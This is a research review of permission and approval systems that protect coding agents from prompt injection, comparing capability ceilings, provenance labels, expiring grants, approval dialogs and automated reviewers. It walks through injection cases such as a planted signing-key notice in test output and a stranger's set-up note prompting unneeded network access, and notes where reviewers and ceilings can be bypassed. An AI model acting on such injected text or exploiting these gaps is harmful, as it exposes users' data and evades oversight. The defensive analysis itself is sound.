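*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets an agent's maximum permissions from the user's request and the project's file names. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives only those two inputs and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into permissions and freezes them. The harness keeps the permissions outside the prompt, so nothing the agent reads later can change them.

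Each permission allows one kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) under a set condition. A file's path must be inside a given folder, and a command must begin with certain words. CapScope checks each part of a joined command separately and rejects commands that insert the output of another command.

Three rules govern the permissions:

1. **Mint:** only trusted code in the harness can create a permission, and it must work from trusted input.
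2. **Derive:** when an agent hands part of the task to a subagent, the harness gives the subagent only those requested permissions that fall under the ceiling.
3. **Invoke:** the harness runs a tool call only if the agent that made it holds a permission covering it.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the rules with a developer who asks for help with failing login tests. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted a notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, along with a new key. Writing that key into a source file would let the attacker forge logins, but a list of dangerous commands would not catch it, because edits to source files are routine. CapScope blocks it because the subagent that reads the test output has no permission to write source code.

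### The 300-run test

The evaluation used five small Python projects, each with one bug. The researchers planted a request in one of five places: the README, a file of instructions for agents, an add-on skill, a source comment or the test output. The request was for something plausible that the repair did not need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The researchers compared CapScope with three alternatives over 75 runs each, with the same model (Qwen3.5-flash) and the same four agents sharing the work.

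| Authorisation | Injected action carried out (of 75) | Repair completed (of 75) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| Task-specific limits shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness usually blocked it, so the improvement did not come from the model being more cautious.

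Task-specific limits alone had a fairly modest effect, reducing successful attacks from 47 to 33. Also giving each agent its own narrower permissions reduced them to 3. The difference partly reflects the choice of attacks. A repair has to change source files, so limits shared by every agent must allow such changes, and an attacker can exploit that. A project that runs offline doesn't need network access, so shared limits that exclude it could be enough in the reporting case.

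All three successful attacks used the agent instructions file. Bouras and colleagues say an injected action can still get through if a subagent has wider permission than its part of the task requires, or if the injected text influences how the main agent describes that part. In both cases, the action must be within the ceiling.

The difference of four repairs between CapScope and no restrictions is small enough to be chance. Only two of CapScope's seven failures came from a ceiling that was too low, because the first model call had left out permission to edit the source. In two others, an agent without write access proposed the right edit, but the edit wasn't passed to the agent that had access. The last three had working code but ran out of time. CapScope's median time was 208 seconds, well below its mean. Some of the delay came from the model repeating attempts that the harness had refused.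 Larger jobs could be harder to predict, and Bouras and colleagues mention changes to a project's dependencies, the outside software it relies on.

### When the agent asks to go above the ceiling

CapScope's design also lets the harness ask the user to approve one extra capability during the task. The researchers turned this off for the evaluation, so the 3 in 75 figure doesn't measure attacks that work by asking the user for approval.

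With approval turned on, the reporting case would go much as before. The Invoke rule blocks the download, the harness asks the user, and the user agrees. The harness treats that answer as trusted input and creates the permission. This follows all three rules, even though the stranger's note shaped the request. One capability can also be as wide as the rule in the earlier example, covering all 20 network operations. The user is still better off than with a lasting rule in one respect, because CapScope starts each session with fresh permissions.

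Bouras and colleagues suggest that a user could protect the agent from repeated attempts by rejecting the first request prompted by an attack. They did not test this, and it looks optimistic because Anthropic's testers rarely refused an openly dangerous command.

A limit that the user can raise whenever the agent asks is only a default. A stricter harness would decide in advance what the agent may ask for. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) does this with PORTICO, a permission system for coding agents. A contract written before the task lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request and under which conditions, and what it can never have. The agent can invoke the listed conditions but cannot add new ones, and it cannot obtain a permission just by giving a reason. In one example, an agent changing a program's timeout setting can request access to a second source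 file but cannot obtain an unrelated packaging note.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar limit for a system that runs agents. The operator writes a manifest for the task that limits the permissions the model can request, and this limit can't increase when the agent delegates work. Without an explicit manifest, the model can request only what was granted at launch, although the operator can deliberately grant more later.

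Either design could stop the request in the reporting case if somebody had left network access out. That decision is hard for a task as vague as getting a stranger's project running. CapScope makes the prediction automatically, but the stranger chose the project's file names, and a name suggesting that the project needs outside data could lead the model to include the download in the ceiling. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names.

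A strict ceiling will also block some legitimate projects. If a project needed the data, the agent would have to stop and report what was missing, and the user would have to start a new task that named the address. The user might do the same for the stranger's project, so the deception could still succeed. But the user would be permitting one address in their own words, instead of accepting a rule the agent had drafted. The extra work seems worthwhile for permissions that could do serious harm, such as sending data out, but excessive for routine ones.

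### Tracking what influenced a request

A document should not have the same power as the user to choose a destination or widen access, according to *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026). To apply that principle to a permission request, the harness needs a record of which texts influenced the request. Provenance tracking provides this by recording where each piece of data came from and carrying that information over to whatever the agent derives from it.

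Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted) described earlier. Data derived from several sources takes the least trusted label among them:

T ⊔ U = U

Everything the model writes after reading the stranger's note therefore gets the label U, including the request for network access.

A finer label would be more useful but is hard to produce. In ordinary software, a tracking tool can follow a value from one memory location to the next, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may paraphrase what it read, let it affect the choice of tool without repeating any of it, or use it again in a later session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise says that unsafe behaviour can arise "from influence, not content alone". Searching the request for the note's wording would therefore miss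 some of the note's influence.

Labelling the whole session avoids such misses, but then the label says little about whether a request is hostile. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, assume in a simulation that the label is present in 95% of attacks, and that 40% of harmless sessions also contain untrusted content. The likelihood ratio is then

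0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4

If 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, the label raises the probability that a request is hostile from 0.1% to only about 0.24%. For a coding agent that reads unfamiliar files in nearly every session, the label would barely change the probability. A harness that presented the label as a sign of attack would therefore nearly always be wrong, though the label is still a good reason to apply stricter rules.

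Some systems keep the label informative by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes decisions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. The trusted agent has the user's privileges but sees a placeholder, such as `#DATA0`, wherever untrusted text would appear. A second agent reads the text with few or no privileges and answers questions about it, and its answers also become placeholders. The trusted agent can pass a placeholder to a tool without seeing what it stands for. To follow instructions in the text, it has to ask to see the text, and the user must approve.

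### Refusing labelled requests

Once a harness detects that untrusted content influenced a request, it can refuse the request, grant less than the agent asked for, or ask the user to approve it, with a warning. Refusal is the safest choice, and its main drawback is that the agent can no longer do some of its work.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of that cost. "HITL load" (HITL stands for human in the loop) counts how often the agent would have to interrupt a person during the tasks it completes. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that break the harness's policy and so need approval. Then

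HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks

The other measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interruptions each. Suppose an agent completes one task without interruptions, completes a second with two, and fails a third after five. The HITL load is 2, TCR@0 is one third and TCR@2 is two thirds. TCR@0 measures how much an agent can do when the harness refuses every call that breaks the policy.

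The researchers measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without interruptions. Adding label tracking raised this to 35.5%, because actions chosen before the agent had read anything untrusted no longer needed approval. FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text behind placeholders, reached 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own design, reached 59.1% by telling the model about the policy so that it could take it into account when planning.

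With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed nearly as many tasks as FIDES (73.2% versus 75.7%) with roughly half as many interruptions (a human-in-the-loop load of 19.2 versus 36.8).

In a second benchmark, WASP, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without interrupting the user. The agent had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading the untrusted text. An agent that has to get a project running must read the project's files, so the AgentDojo results are a better guide to the downsides of refusal in the reporting case.

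A low HITL load does not show that users answer the remaining questions well. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any action caused by an injection. Asking broader questions also lowers the load. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten tasks needs one answer instead of ten. In the reporting case, asking whether the user trusts the set-up note would at least draw attention to the source of the claim. But a user who said yes would be trusting everything in the note, and would not be asked again about actions based on it.

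### Granting less than the agent asked for

If the agent asks for a rule covering 20 network operations, the harness can offer to allow only the single download. The user of an honest project loses nothing, and an attacker doesn't get the excess permissions. However, the attacker could still have invented the need for that download.

CapScope already trims requests this way when one agent delegates to another, by dropping whatever exceeds the ceiling. Its repair rate suggests that the work can still be done after trimming, although the test did not cover trimming requests addressed to a user. A harness that trims requests also has to work out the narrower version, which is easy for one command with one address and harder for a command that starts other programs.

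### Asking with a warning

Kim and colleagues' system, PFI, takes the third approach. Its alert shows the untrusted text, its source, the agent's intended use for it, and whether it would serve as data or as instructions. In one example close to the reporting case, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the guide comes from an attacker. PFI displays the guide's instructions and prompts the user to confirm whether they fully trust the instructions.

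On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 39% to 81% of tasks, depending on the model. With PFI, the rate was zero for all four models. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the user received an alert, because the user might refuse. An agent that sent an alert before every tool call also scored zero. The result shows that PFI rarely, if ever, let an attack through without alerting the user, but not that users would respond correctly to the alerts.

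PFI's clearer advantage was that users got fewer questions. It produced 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.11 for the agent that asked about every call. On a set of tasks using shell commands, the figures were 1.05 and 1.84.

However, PFI with GPT-4o reduced the share of tasks completed from about 81% to 62% on AgentDojo and from 89% to 68% on the shell tasks. It also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and more than three times as long on the shell tasks. In 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed, about three quarters of PFI's failures happened because the model mishandled the placeholders. Newer models may do better, since the models tested date from 2024.

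PFI also lets users choose "Trust Once", "Trust Always" or "Trust Never", and stores the choice for later data with the same recorded attributes. "Trust Always" is a lasting rule about a source, and it could do more damage than a rule about one command because it removes the warning from all later data with those attributes.

Aljumaily and colleagues examined how warnings combine with a fixed limit. They simulated 13 tasks and assumed the worst case, a model that always obeys the attacker and keeps trying. With a monitor that allowed only actions the user's request authorised, attacks succeeded in 23.1% of runs, and none were severe. Adding human review of actions in labelled sessions cut this to 8.7% but caused 0.57 interruptions per harmless task. Review based only on an action's severity added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every severe action.

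Without the monitor, human review failed completely, and the attacker achieved a severe action in every run. The simulated reviewer catches a bad request 90% of the time at first and becomes less reliable with each further request. Leaving out general fatigue, the probability that at least one of n bad requests gets through is

1 − ∏ₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ (0.9 × 0.93ᵏ)

This is 10% for one request, about 71% for five and about 99% for ten. Limiting the number of questions per task helps. When the harness automatically refused everything after the first question, the share of runs with a severe action fell from 100% to 17.3%.

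Such a limit does little in the reporting case, where the attacker needs only one approval. The 90% figure is also a generous assumption. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would approve the first one about 86% of the time.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the monitor with two small real models, but did not test the human review or the labelling. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. They acknowledge that the monitor had an unusual advantage, because its permissions came from the same list that defined what counted as authorised. A real harness has no such list for a vague request.

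These results support narrowing as the default. A harness could decline to create any lasting rule from a labelled request, offer a one-time grant instead, and show where the idea came from. Outright refusal makes more sense when a single action could do serious harm. Narrowing would also focus the user's attention on proposals to expand permissions and on whether a less intrusive alternative exists, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends.

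### One-time grants and automatic expiry

Scope determines what an agent can do with a permission, and duration determines how long an attacker has to exploit it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, combine the two in a single count. At each step t of a task, let A_t be the set of actions the agent is allowed and N_t the set it needs at that step. The exposure is

Σ_t |A_t \ N_t|

Suppose getting the reporting project running takes ten steps and the user grants network access at step 3, where the agent makes the download.

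| Grant | Exposure if the project needs the data | Exposure if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 network operations until the task ends | 159 | 160 |
| All 20 operations for one step | 19 | 20 |
| Only this download until the task ends | 7 | 8 |
| Only this download for one step | 0 | 1 |

Shortening a grant and narrowing it each remove most of the exposure, but both are still needed. In a test of another permission system, *AgentCap* (2026), a version that limited only the lifetime and number of calls still allowed eight calls before its budget ran out. The full system, with scope limits and other checks, blocked all three malicious calls in that scenario. If the project doesn't need the data, even the smallest grant, in the last row of the table, gives the stranger one connection, and no expiry date can prevent that.

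*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a strict form of one-time grant, in which each confirmation allows one execution of one exact action. If the action or its consequences change, the user has to approve again. Software outside the model writes the confirmation, and the user's answer to a question about the task does not authorise anything. This would prevent an agent from reusing an approval to upload the user's files or contact a different server.

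Having the permission expire at the end of the task would stop a second attacker from using the download rule a month later, in another project, without the user seeing a permission prompt, but it would not prevent an upload at step 8 of the task in which the user granted the permission.

To close that gap, a permission has to end when the work that justified it ends. Yu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply, a planted delivery receipt contained a request for another email to an outside address. The second email went out in all nine runs where the permission to send stayed active, and in none of the three where it expired after each step. The agent finished its own work in every run. But the test covered one workflow, and the software that ended each permission already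 had the exact requirements of every step.

PORTICO tries to supply that knowledge in its contract, which names the events that end a permission. In the timeout example, the agent loses access to the second source file once the relevant tests pass. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its purpose had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. The rejections follow almost directly from the design. The more informative finding is that both versions completed the tasks equally well, so early expiry did not interfere with the work.

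In the reporting case, the harness could end network access as soon as the download command finished. Later text in the project could not restore that access on its own, but it could lead the agent to ask again, and human approval is one of the events PORTICO accepts as grounds for a new grant.

### Revocation

Revocation withdraws a permission that would otherwise continue. If the user deletes the download rule, the agent can't use it for further connections in any project. But someone has to decide to delete the rule, whereas automatic expiry works even if no one becomes suspicious.

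Withdrawing a permission also has to work the way users expect. Old sessions in Claude Cowork keep their permission to delete files, but Michael and Roesner found that the dialog's warning suggested they would not.

Santos-Grueiro notes that if several actions run at once, the harness must check the permission again immediately before each takes effect. Otherwise, an action that passed an earlier check can still go ahead after the permission is withdrawn. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that when an action involves an outside service, revoking permission can block a second attempt but leave it unclear whether the first succeeded.

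When an agent has passed work to other agents, the user's withdrawal of consent may not reach them all. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that another agent may continue as if the user still consented, and that recipients may already have stored sensitive data. In the reporting case, deleting the rule would stop the next upload, but the stranger would keep anything the agent had already sent.

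## Making the approval dialog show what is being granted

A better dialog might keep a user from approving the wrong request, whereas a ceiling or an expiry date limits the damage if they do approve it. The dialogs that Checkmarx and Wiz reported misdescribed the action, and researchers now have fairly good designs for preventing that. In the reporting case, however, the dialog is accurate and the user still doesn't know whether the project needs the data.

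### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised the problem of false displays long before AI agents. A signature covers a string of bits, but software decides how those bits appear on the signer's screen. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers see only one of the bits' possible representations. The requirement that the display match the signed content is known as "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that strong cryptography is not enough. If the signer's computer malfunctions or someone has tampered with it, a signature can wrongly make a person liable or release them from liability.

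Makers of hardware wallets, the small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, gave the device its own screen so that malicious software on the computer can't change what the user reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that under European payment rules, the code that authorises a remote payment works only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies these ideas to coding agents under the name Consent Integrity. Let A be the action the agent wants to take and R(A) the description the user sees. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions:

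1. Truthful rendering: a trusted component outside the agent produces R(A) from the action itself, ignoring the agent's own description.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, reads of passwords and irreversible deletion, even if the command disguises them.
3. Trusted path: the user reads R(A) and answers through a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer.
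4. Bind-to-execution: no different action A′ can run under the user's approval of A.

Binding matters because software can swap the action after the user has answered. *Approve What, Exactly?* measured binding in eight approval mechanisms from toolkits for building agents. In four of them, the action could be changed after the user had approved it.

A shell command is also harder to display than a contract. A signer can read a contract's terms, but a short command may start a long script. No analyser can interpret every program, so Weng allows a weaker form of faithfulness. If the trusted component can't work out what an action does, it must label the action uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe.

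### Weng's prototype and its trusted tools

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python that analyse a command and describe it. It reverses common ways of disguising a command, and also reads any local script the command runs. This would help when a project's test command does something other than run tests.

Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 attack commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and silently passed the rest. For normal use, Weng took 28,798 commands from tldr-pages, a community collection of examples. The prototype marked 87.0% of these uninspectable and let only 4.1% run without a prompt.

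The list of trusted tools links the two error rates. In simplified form, a command runs without a prompt if its program is on the list T and the analyser finds nothing dangerous. Adding programs to the list can only enlarge the set of commands that pass:

T ⊆ T′ ⇒ Pass(T) ⊆ Pass(T′)

A longer list of trusted programs spares the user some questions about ordinary commands but lets more misuse through. All 133 silent passes went through a trusted program. Of the ordinary commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on the list. An empty list would stop all silent passes, but the user would have to answer a question about every command.

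Better analysis can ease this trade-off. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the analyser to recognise more kinds of file writes and password reads. Of the remaining passes, 85 look minor because they only wrote to temporary folders.

However, the 90.0% figure overstates how informative the warnings were. Only 405 of the misuses received a specific warning. The prototype marked another 792 (59.5%) uninspectable, but it also gave that label to 87.0% of the ordinary commands, so the label gives the user no reason to suspect an attack. The two collections cover different programs, and tldr-pages includes thousands of tools that most developers never use. Someone who mostly uses a few familiar programs would probably see the label less often.

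These figures measure the analyser alone. Weng assumed that the trusted component intercepts every action and that the agent can't interfere with the channel to the user, but built neither the interception nor the protected channel. The prototype refused all three swapped actions in a small test of binding, but binding also depends on interception. If the agent can act without going through the trusted component, none of the four conditions protects the user from those actions.

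### Dialogs outside the agent's reach

Later systems include some of what Weng assumed. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval dialog placed in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't draw over it. The software reads the recipient, amount or file from the form the agent is about to submit, and checks these values again just before submission. It also tracks whether each value came from the user's instruction or from the page. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without this dialog and never with it.

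A program stood in for the user in those tests. The result shows that the dialog contained enough evidence to refuse the attacks, but people may overlook or misread that evidence.

*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a similar system that sends the dialog to the user's phone. In its simulations, the dialog's effectiveness depended heavily on how the approver read it. The agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while it requested something else. When the agent wrote the description, 54% of attacks succeeded. When trusted code wrote it, 3% succeeded against a simulated approver who compared the dialog with the task. The rate was still 54% for a simulated approver who trusted the agent's words whenever they were visible, even though the agent's explanation was in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box and the explanation in it lowered that rate to 5%.

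Weng's definition concerns single actions, but a reusable rule lets other actions run under the same approval. The harness therefore has to bind the approval to the rule π, and the dialog has to describe the whole set of actions that match the rule, ⟦π⟧, not just today's download.

The phone system's "allow similar" option handles this well. Trusted code writes the rule, and every recipient, account, file path and web address stays fixed. Only an amount, up to a cap, and free text of limited length may vary. In the reporting case, a rule like that would let the agent contact only the address in the set-up note.

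An option to grant lasting permission can make careless approval more harmful. In simulated attacks that tried to reuse a permission for a new recipient, the option cut the success rate from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive approver. For one who sometimes approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless answer also covered later actions. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates themselves, so the direction of these effects is more useful than their size.

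### A truthful request for something unnecessary

Suppose the reporting project's dialog meets all of Weng's conditions. The user sees the real command, the real address and the full rule, and the harness runs nothing outside that rule. The request is truthful because the display matches ⟦π⟧. Whether it is necessary depends on N, the set of operations that the task needs:

⟦π⟧ ⊆ N

Ordinary code can check whether the dialog is truthful by comparing the display with the rule. To check whether the requested permissions are necessary, somebody has to know N, and none of the four conditions involves the task. In the reporting case, a completely accurate dialog would still display a request for 20 unnecessary operations.

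Showing the action truthfully therefore defeats a request that misdescribes it, but a request with an excessive scope or an invented need can still pass every check. Weng leaves open whether people understand an accurate display, and *Approve What, Exactly?* acknowledges that a person can approve a harmful action even when the dialog shows it truthfully.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) gives an example in which the approver was a model rather than a person. A browser agent reached a page asking it to grant access that its task didn't need. The page showed the name of the requested scope, which included the word "privileged". The researchers tried three versions of the page, including one that asked the reader to review the details before approving. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted the access in all 30 attack runs. A gate that compared the request with limits declared for the task stopped the attack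 every time and still let authorised requests through. The display was the same with and without the gate, so the improvement came from comparing the request with the task.

Prompting a model to consider whether the task needs the permission can also help, but less reliably. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested this on models that operate phones. A short prompt substantially reduced unnecessary grants by the more permissive models, but some models also refused more permissions that their tasks needed. A stricter step-by-step prompt substantially reduced legitimate grants overall. In the reporting case, a model prompted this way would probably take its answer from the stranger's note.

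Software practitioners also seem to want the comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from interviews and a survey that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

### What helped people decide

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see in an approval dialog. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which sounds harmless unless the user knows the agent built the file from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the dialog, each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

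| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

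Refusals of unsafe requests were about 31 percentage points higher with the fullest dialog than with the simplest, and refusals of legitimate requests were about 6 points higher, so people did not simply refuse more of everything. Most of the gain came from adding information. The extra benefit of organising it is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 fewer unsafe approvals per 100 and a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The study also added the restriction and the log together, so it can't separate their effects.

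Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If only 1 request in 1,000 were hostile and people kept refusing at the same rates, the fullest dialog would cause about 187 mistaken refusals for each attack it stopped. People who rarely see attacks would probably refuse less often and miss more of them. The volunteers were also asked to approve actions rather than wider permissions. Their scenarios included a restriction that the unsafe requests broke, whereas the user in the reporting case only asked to get a project running.

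In *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs*, Petracca, Grossklags and colleagues (2018) built and tested EnTrust, a version of Android whose permission prompts name the user's command and each program that acted on it. In one task, people asked a voice assistant to create a note, and the assistant secretly tried to capture the screen. EnTrust's prompt asked whether to allow the capture in response to the command "create a note".

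Among people not warned about attacks, the screen capture succeeded for 9 of 11 on ordinary Android and 3 of 11 with EnTrust. But five of the ordinary Android users never saw a prompt, because they had already let the assistant capture the screen for another purpose. Among those who saw a prompt, 4 of 6 approved it on ordinary Android and 3 of 11 with EnTrust. These groups are too small to show that the wording helped.

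EnTrust stores each approval with the command it was given for, so permission to take a screenshot doesn't carry over to creating a note. The approval rules that coding agents store don't include that link.

### The reporting dialog, redesigned

Based on these results, the reporting project's dialog should start with the task and end with the agent's reason for the request, so that the user reads the request first.

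| Part of the dialog | What the user reads | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Your task | "Get this reporting project running" | In part: Hossain and colleagues showed the user's restriction along with a log |
| Action now | "Download one file", with the full address | Yes, for approving actions, by Hossain and colleagues |
| Permission requested | "Use the download program with any address, in every project, until you delete this rule" | Proposal |
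| This would also allow | "Uploading files from this computer" and "Contacting any other server" | Proposal |
| What prompted this | "This address appears in the set-up note that came with the project" | In part: Petracca and colleagues named programs, not files |
| Agent's reason (not checked) | "To fetch the sample data" | No, only on simulated and model approvers |
| Answers | "Refuse and try the project without it", "Download this file once" or "Review the lasting rule" | Proposal |

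The dialog includes examples of what else the rule allows because an exact scope can be hard to picture. A pattern with an asterisk and a sentence about uploading files may describe the same permission, but most people would probably find the sentence easier to judge. The vendor should write these examples in advance for common programs and put the most harmful ones first, because an attacker could influence the choice if the model made it after reading the stranger's note.

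The harness can look for what prompted the request by searching the files the agent has read for the address in the request. If the search finds nothing, the dialog should list the untrusted files the agent has read, since it may have paraphrased one of them. The harness also has to use its own record of which file it opened, because *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that attackers can forge information about who wrote something.

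Whether the dialog should show the agent's reason at all is less clear. The simulated approver who trusted the agent did much better without it. But an attentive user can learn from the reason which claim to check, and in the reporting case that claim is easy to test. Showing the reason but labeling it as unchecked seems a reasonable compromise, particularly because many people in the phone studies thought the developer's reason came from the operating system. If tests showed that people ignored the label, it would be better to hide the reason until the user asked for it.

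Downloading the file once avoids the excessive scope, but the user still can't tell from the screen whether the note is true. If the need is invented, the most useful answer is "Refuse and try the project without it", because the project then runs and the user learns that the note was wrong before anything has connected to the stranger's server.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the fullest dialog than with the simplest one, which would add 28 minutes over 100 requests. If a harness used the fullest dialog for every routine command, people would soon learn to click past it. The long form makes more sense for requests that would create a lasting rule or open a new route out of the machine, and the short form for a single action that the user can undo.

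## Letting a second model decide the request

A longer dialog protects users only if they read it. As an alternative, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer an automated reviewer, a second model or classifier that decides permission requests in place of the user. In the reporting case, the reviewer would receive the request to download the sample data, and the user might never see it.

### How Codex and Claude Code use a reviewer

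In Codex, the reviewer decides requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists these as commands the agent asks to run outside the sandbox, network connections the sandbox blocked, edits outside the permitted folders, tool calls that need approval, and browser visits to a new site. By default, these requests still go to a person, as Vaughan notes in *The End of Code Review?* (2026). Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

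The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

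In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness decides which actions need review without waiting for the model to ask. It applies the stored rules first, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic has made this mode the default on every plan, though unattended runs start in manual mode.

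The classifier follows two kinds of written rules. It must block any action that matches a "hard deny" rule, and the built-in hard deny rule covers sending sensitive data out. It also blocks actions that match a "soft deny" rule, unless an exception or the user's explicit instruction overrides the rule. Anthropic says general requests don't count as explicit, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. After a block, Claude usually receives only the name of the rule and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

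According to the companies, neither reviewer creates a lasting permission. OpenAI calls its feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and in Claude Code the user, not the reviewer, adds allow rules. Claude Code also limits network access more tightly than a command rule can. Commands in its sandbox have no network access by default, so Claude lists the hosts a command needs. If the classifier approves, the harness opens those hosts for that command alone. A stored rule for the command doesn't skip this review. In the reporting case, the user would therefore not have to accept a rule covering 20 network operations, and a rule left over from an earlier project would do less harm.

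Users can still grant lasting permissions in another way. When auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to draft a list of servers and repositories for the classifier to trust. It bases the draft partly on the project's README, its configuration files, and the hosts in Claude's recent commands. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, and an accepted draft applies to all their projects. If a stranger wrote the project, the user could unknowingly approve entries that the stranger influenced, as can also happen when they accept a rule proposed during a task. This risk is inferred from the documentation, not from a reported attack.

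### What the reviewer reads

The two companies made nearly opposite choices about the reviewer's inputs.

| Material | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages and reasons | Yes, those shown to the user | No |
| Tool output, such as the contents of files | Yes, where relevant | No |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

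Codex's reviewer can see that the download address came from the set-up note. This helps if the note contains an order that conflicts with the user's instructions, which is one of the things OpenAI wants the reviewer to catch. But the stranger's note contains no order. It gives the reviewer the same false account it gave the agent, and the agent's justification repeats that account.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and withholds tool output because hostile text enters there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier can block this without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere. The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the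 classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier caught the most when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The separation is incomplete because the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that a stranger may have written if the repository was downloaded. All three successful attacks on CapScope used a file of this kind. Anthropic does ignore classifier rules in a repository's settings files, because an attacker could use them to approve malicious actions. Anthropic's list of the classifier's inputs covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions Anthropic's server now does the review, so the list may not be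 exact for those sessions.

User messages weigh heavily in the decision. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, tested auto mode by having Claude propose particular tool calls. When the instruction was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. A user who pastes a stranger's set-up steps into the chat may therefore give them an authority they wouldn't have in a file.

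Claude Code's classifier receives the user's request and the download command, and Codex's reviewer also receives the note. All of these are the same whether or not the project needs the data, so neither reviewer can tell the two cases apart. As with the agent, the rate at which each reviewer blocks needed downloads and the rate at which it approves unneeded ones add up to 1.

If the agent had first run the project without the data, the input to Codex's reviewer would include the tool output, which could show that the project works. The input to Claude Code's classifier would show only that the agent had run it. Withholding tool output therefore removes evidence against the stranger's story along with the story itself.

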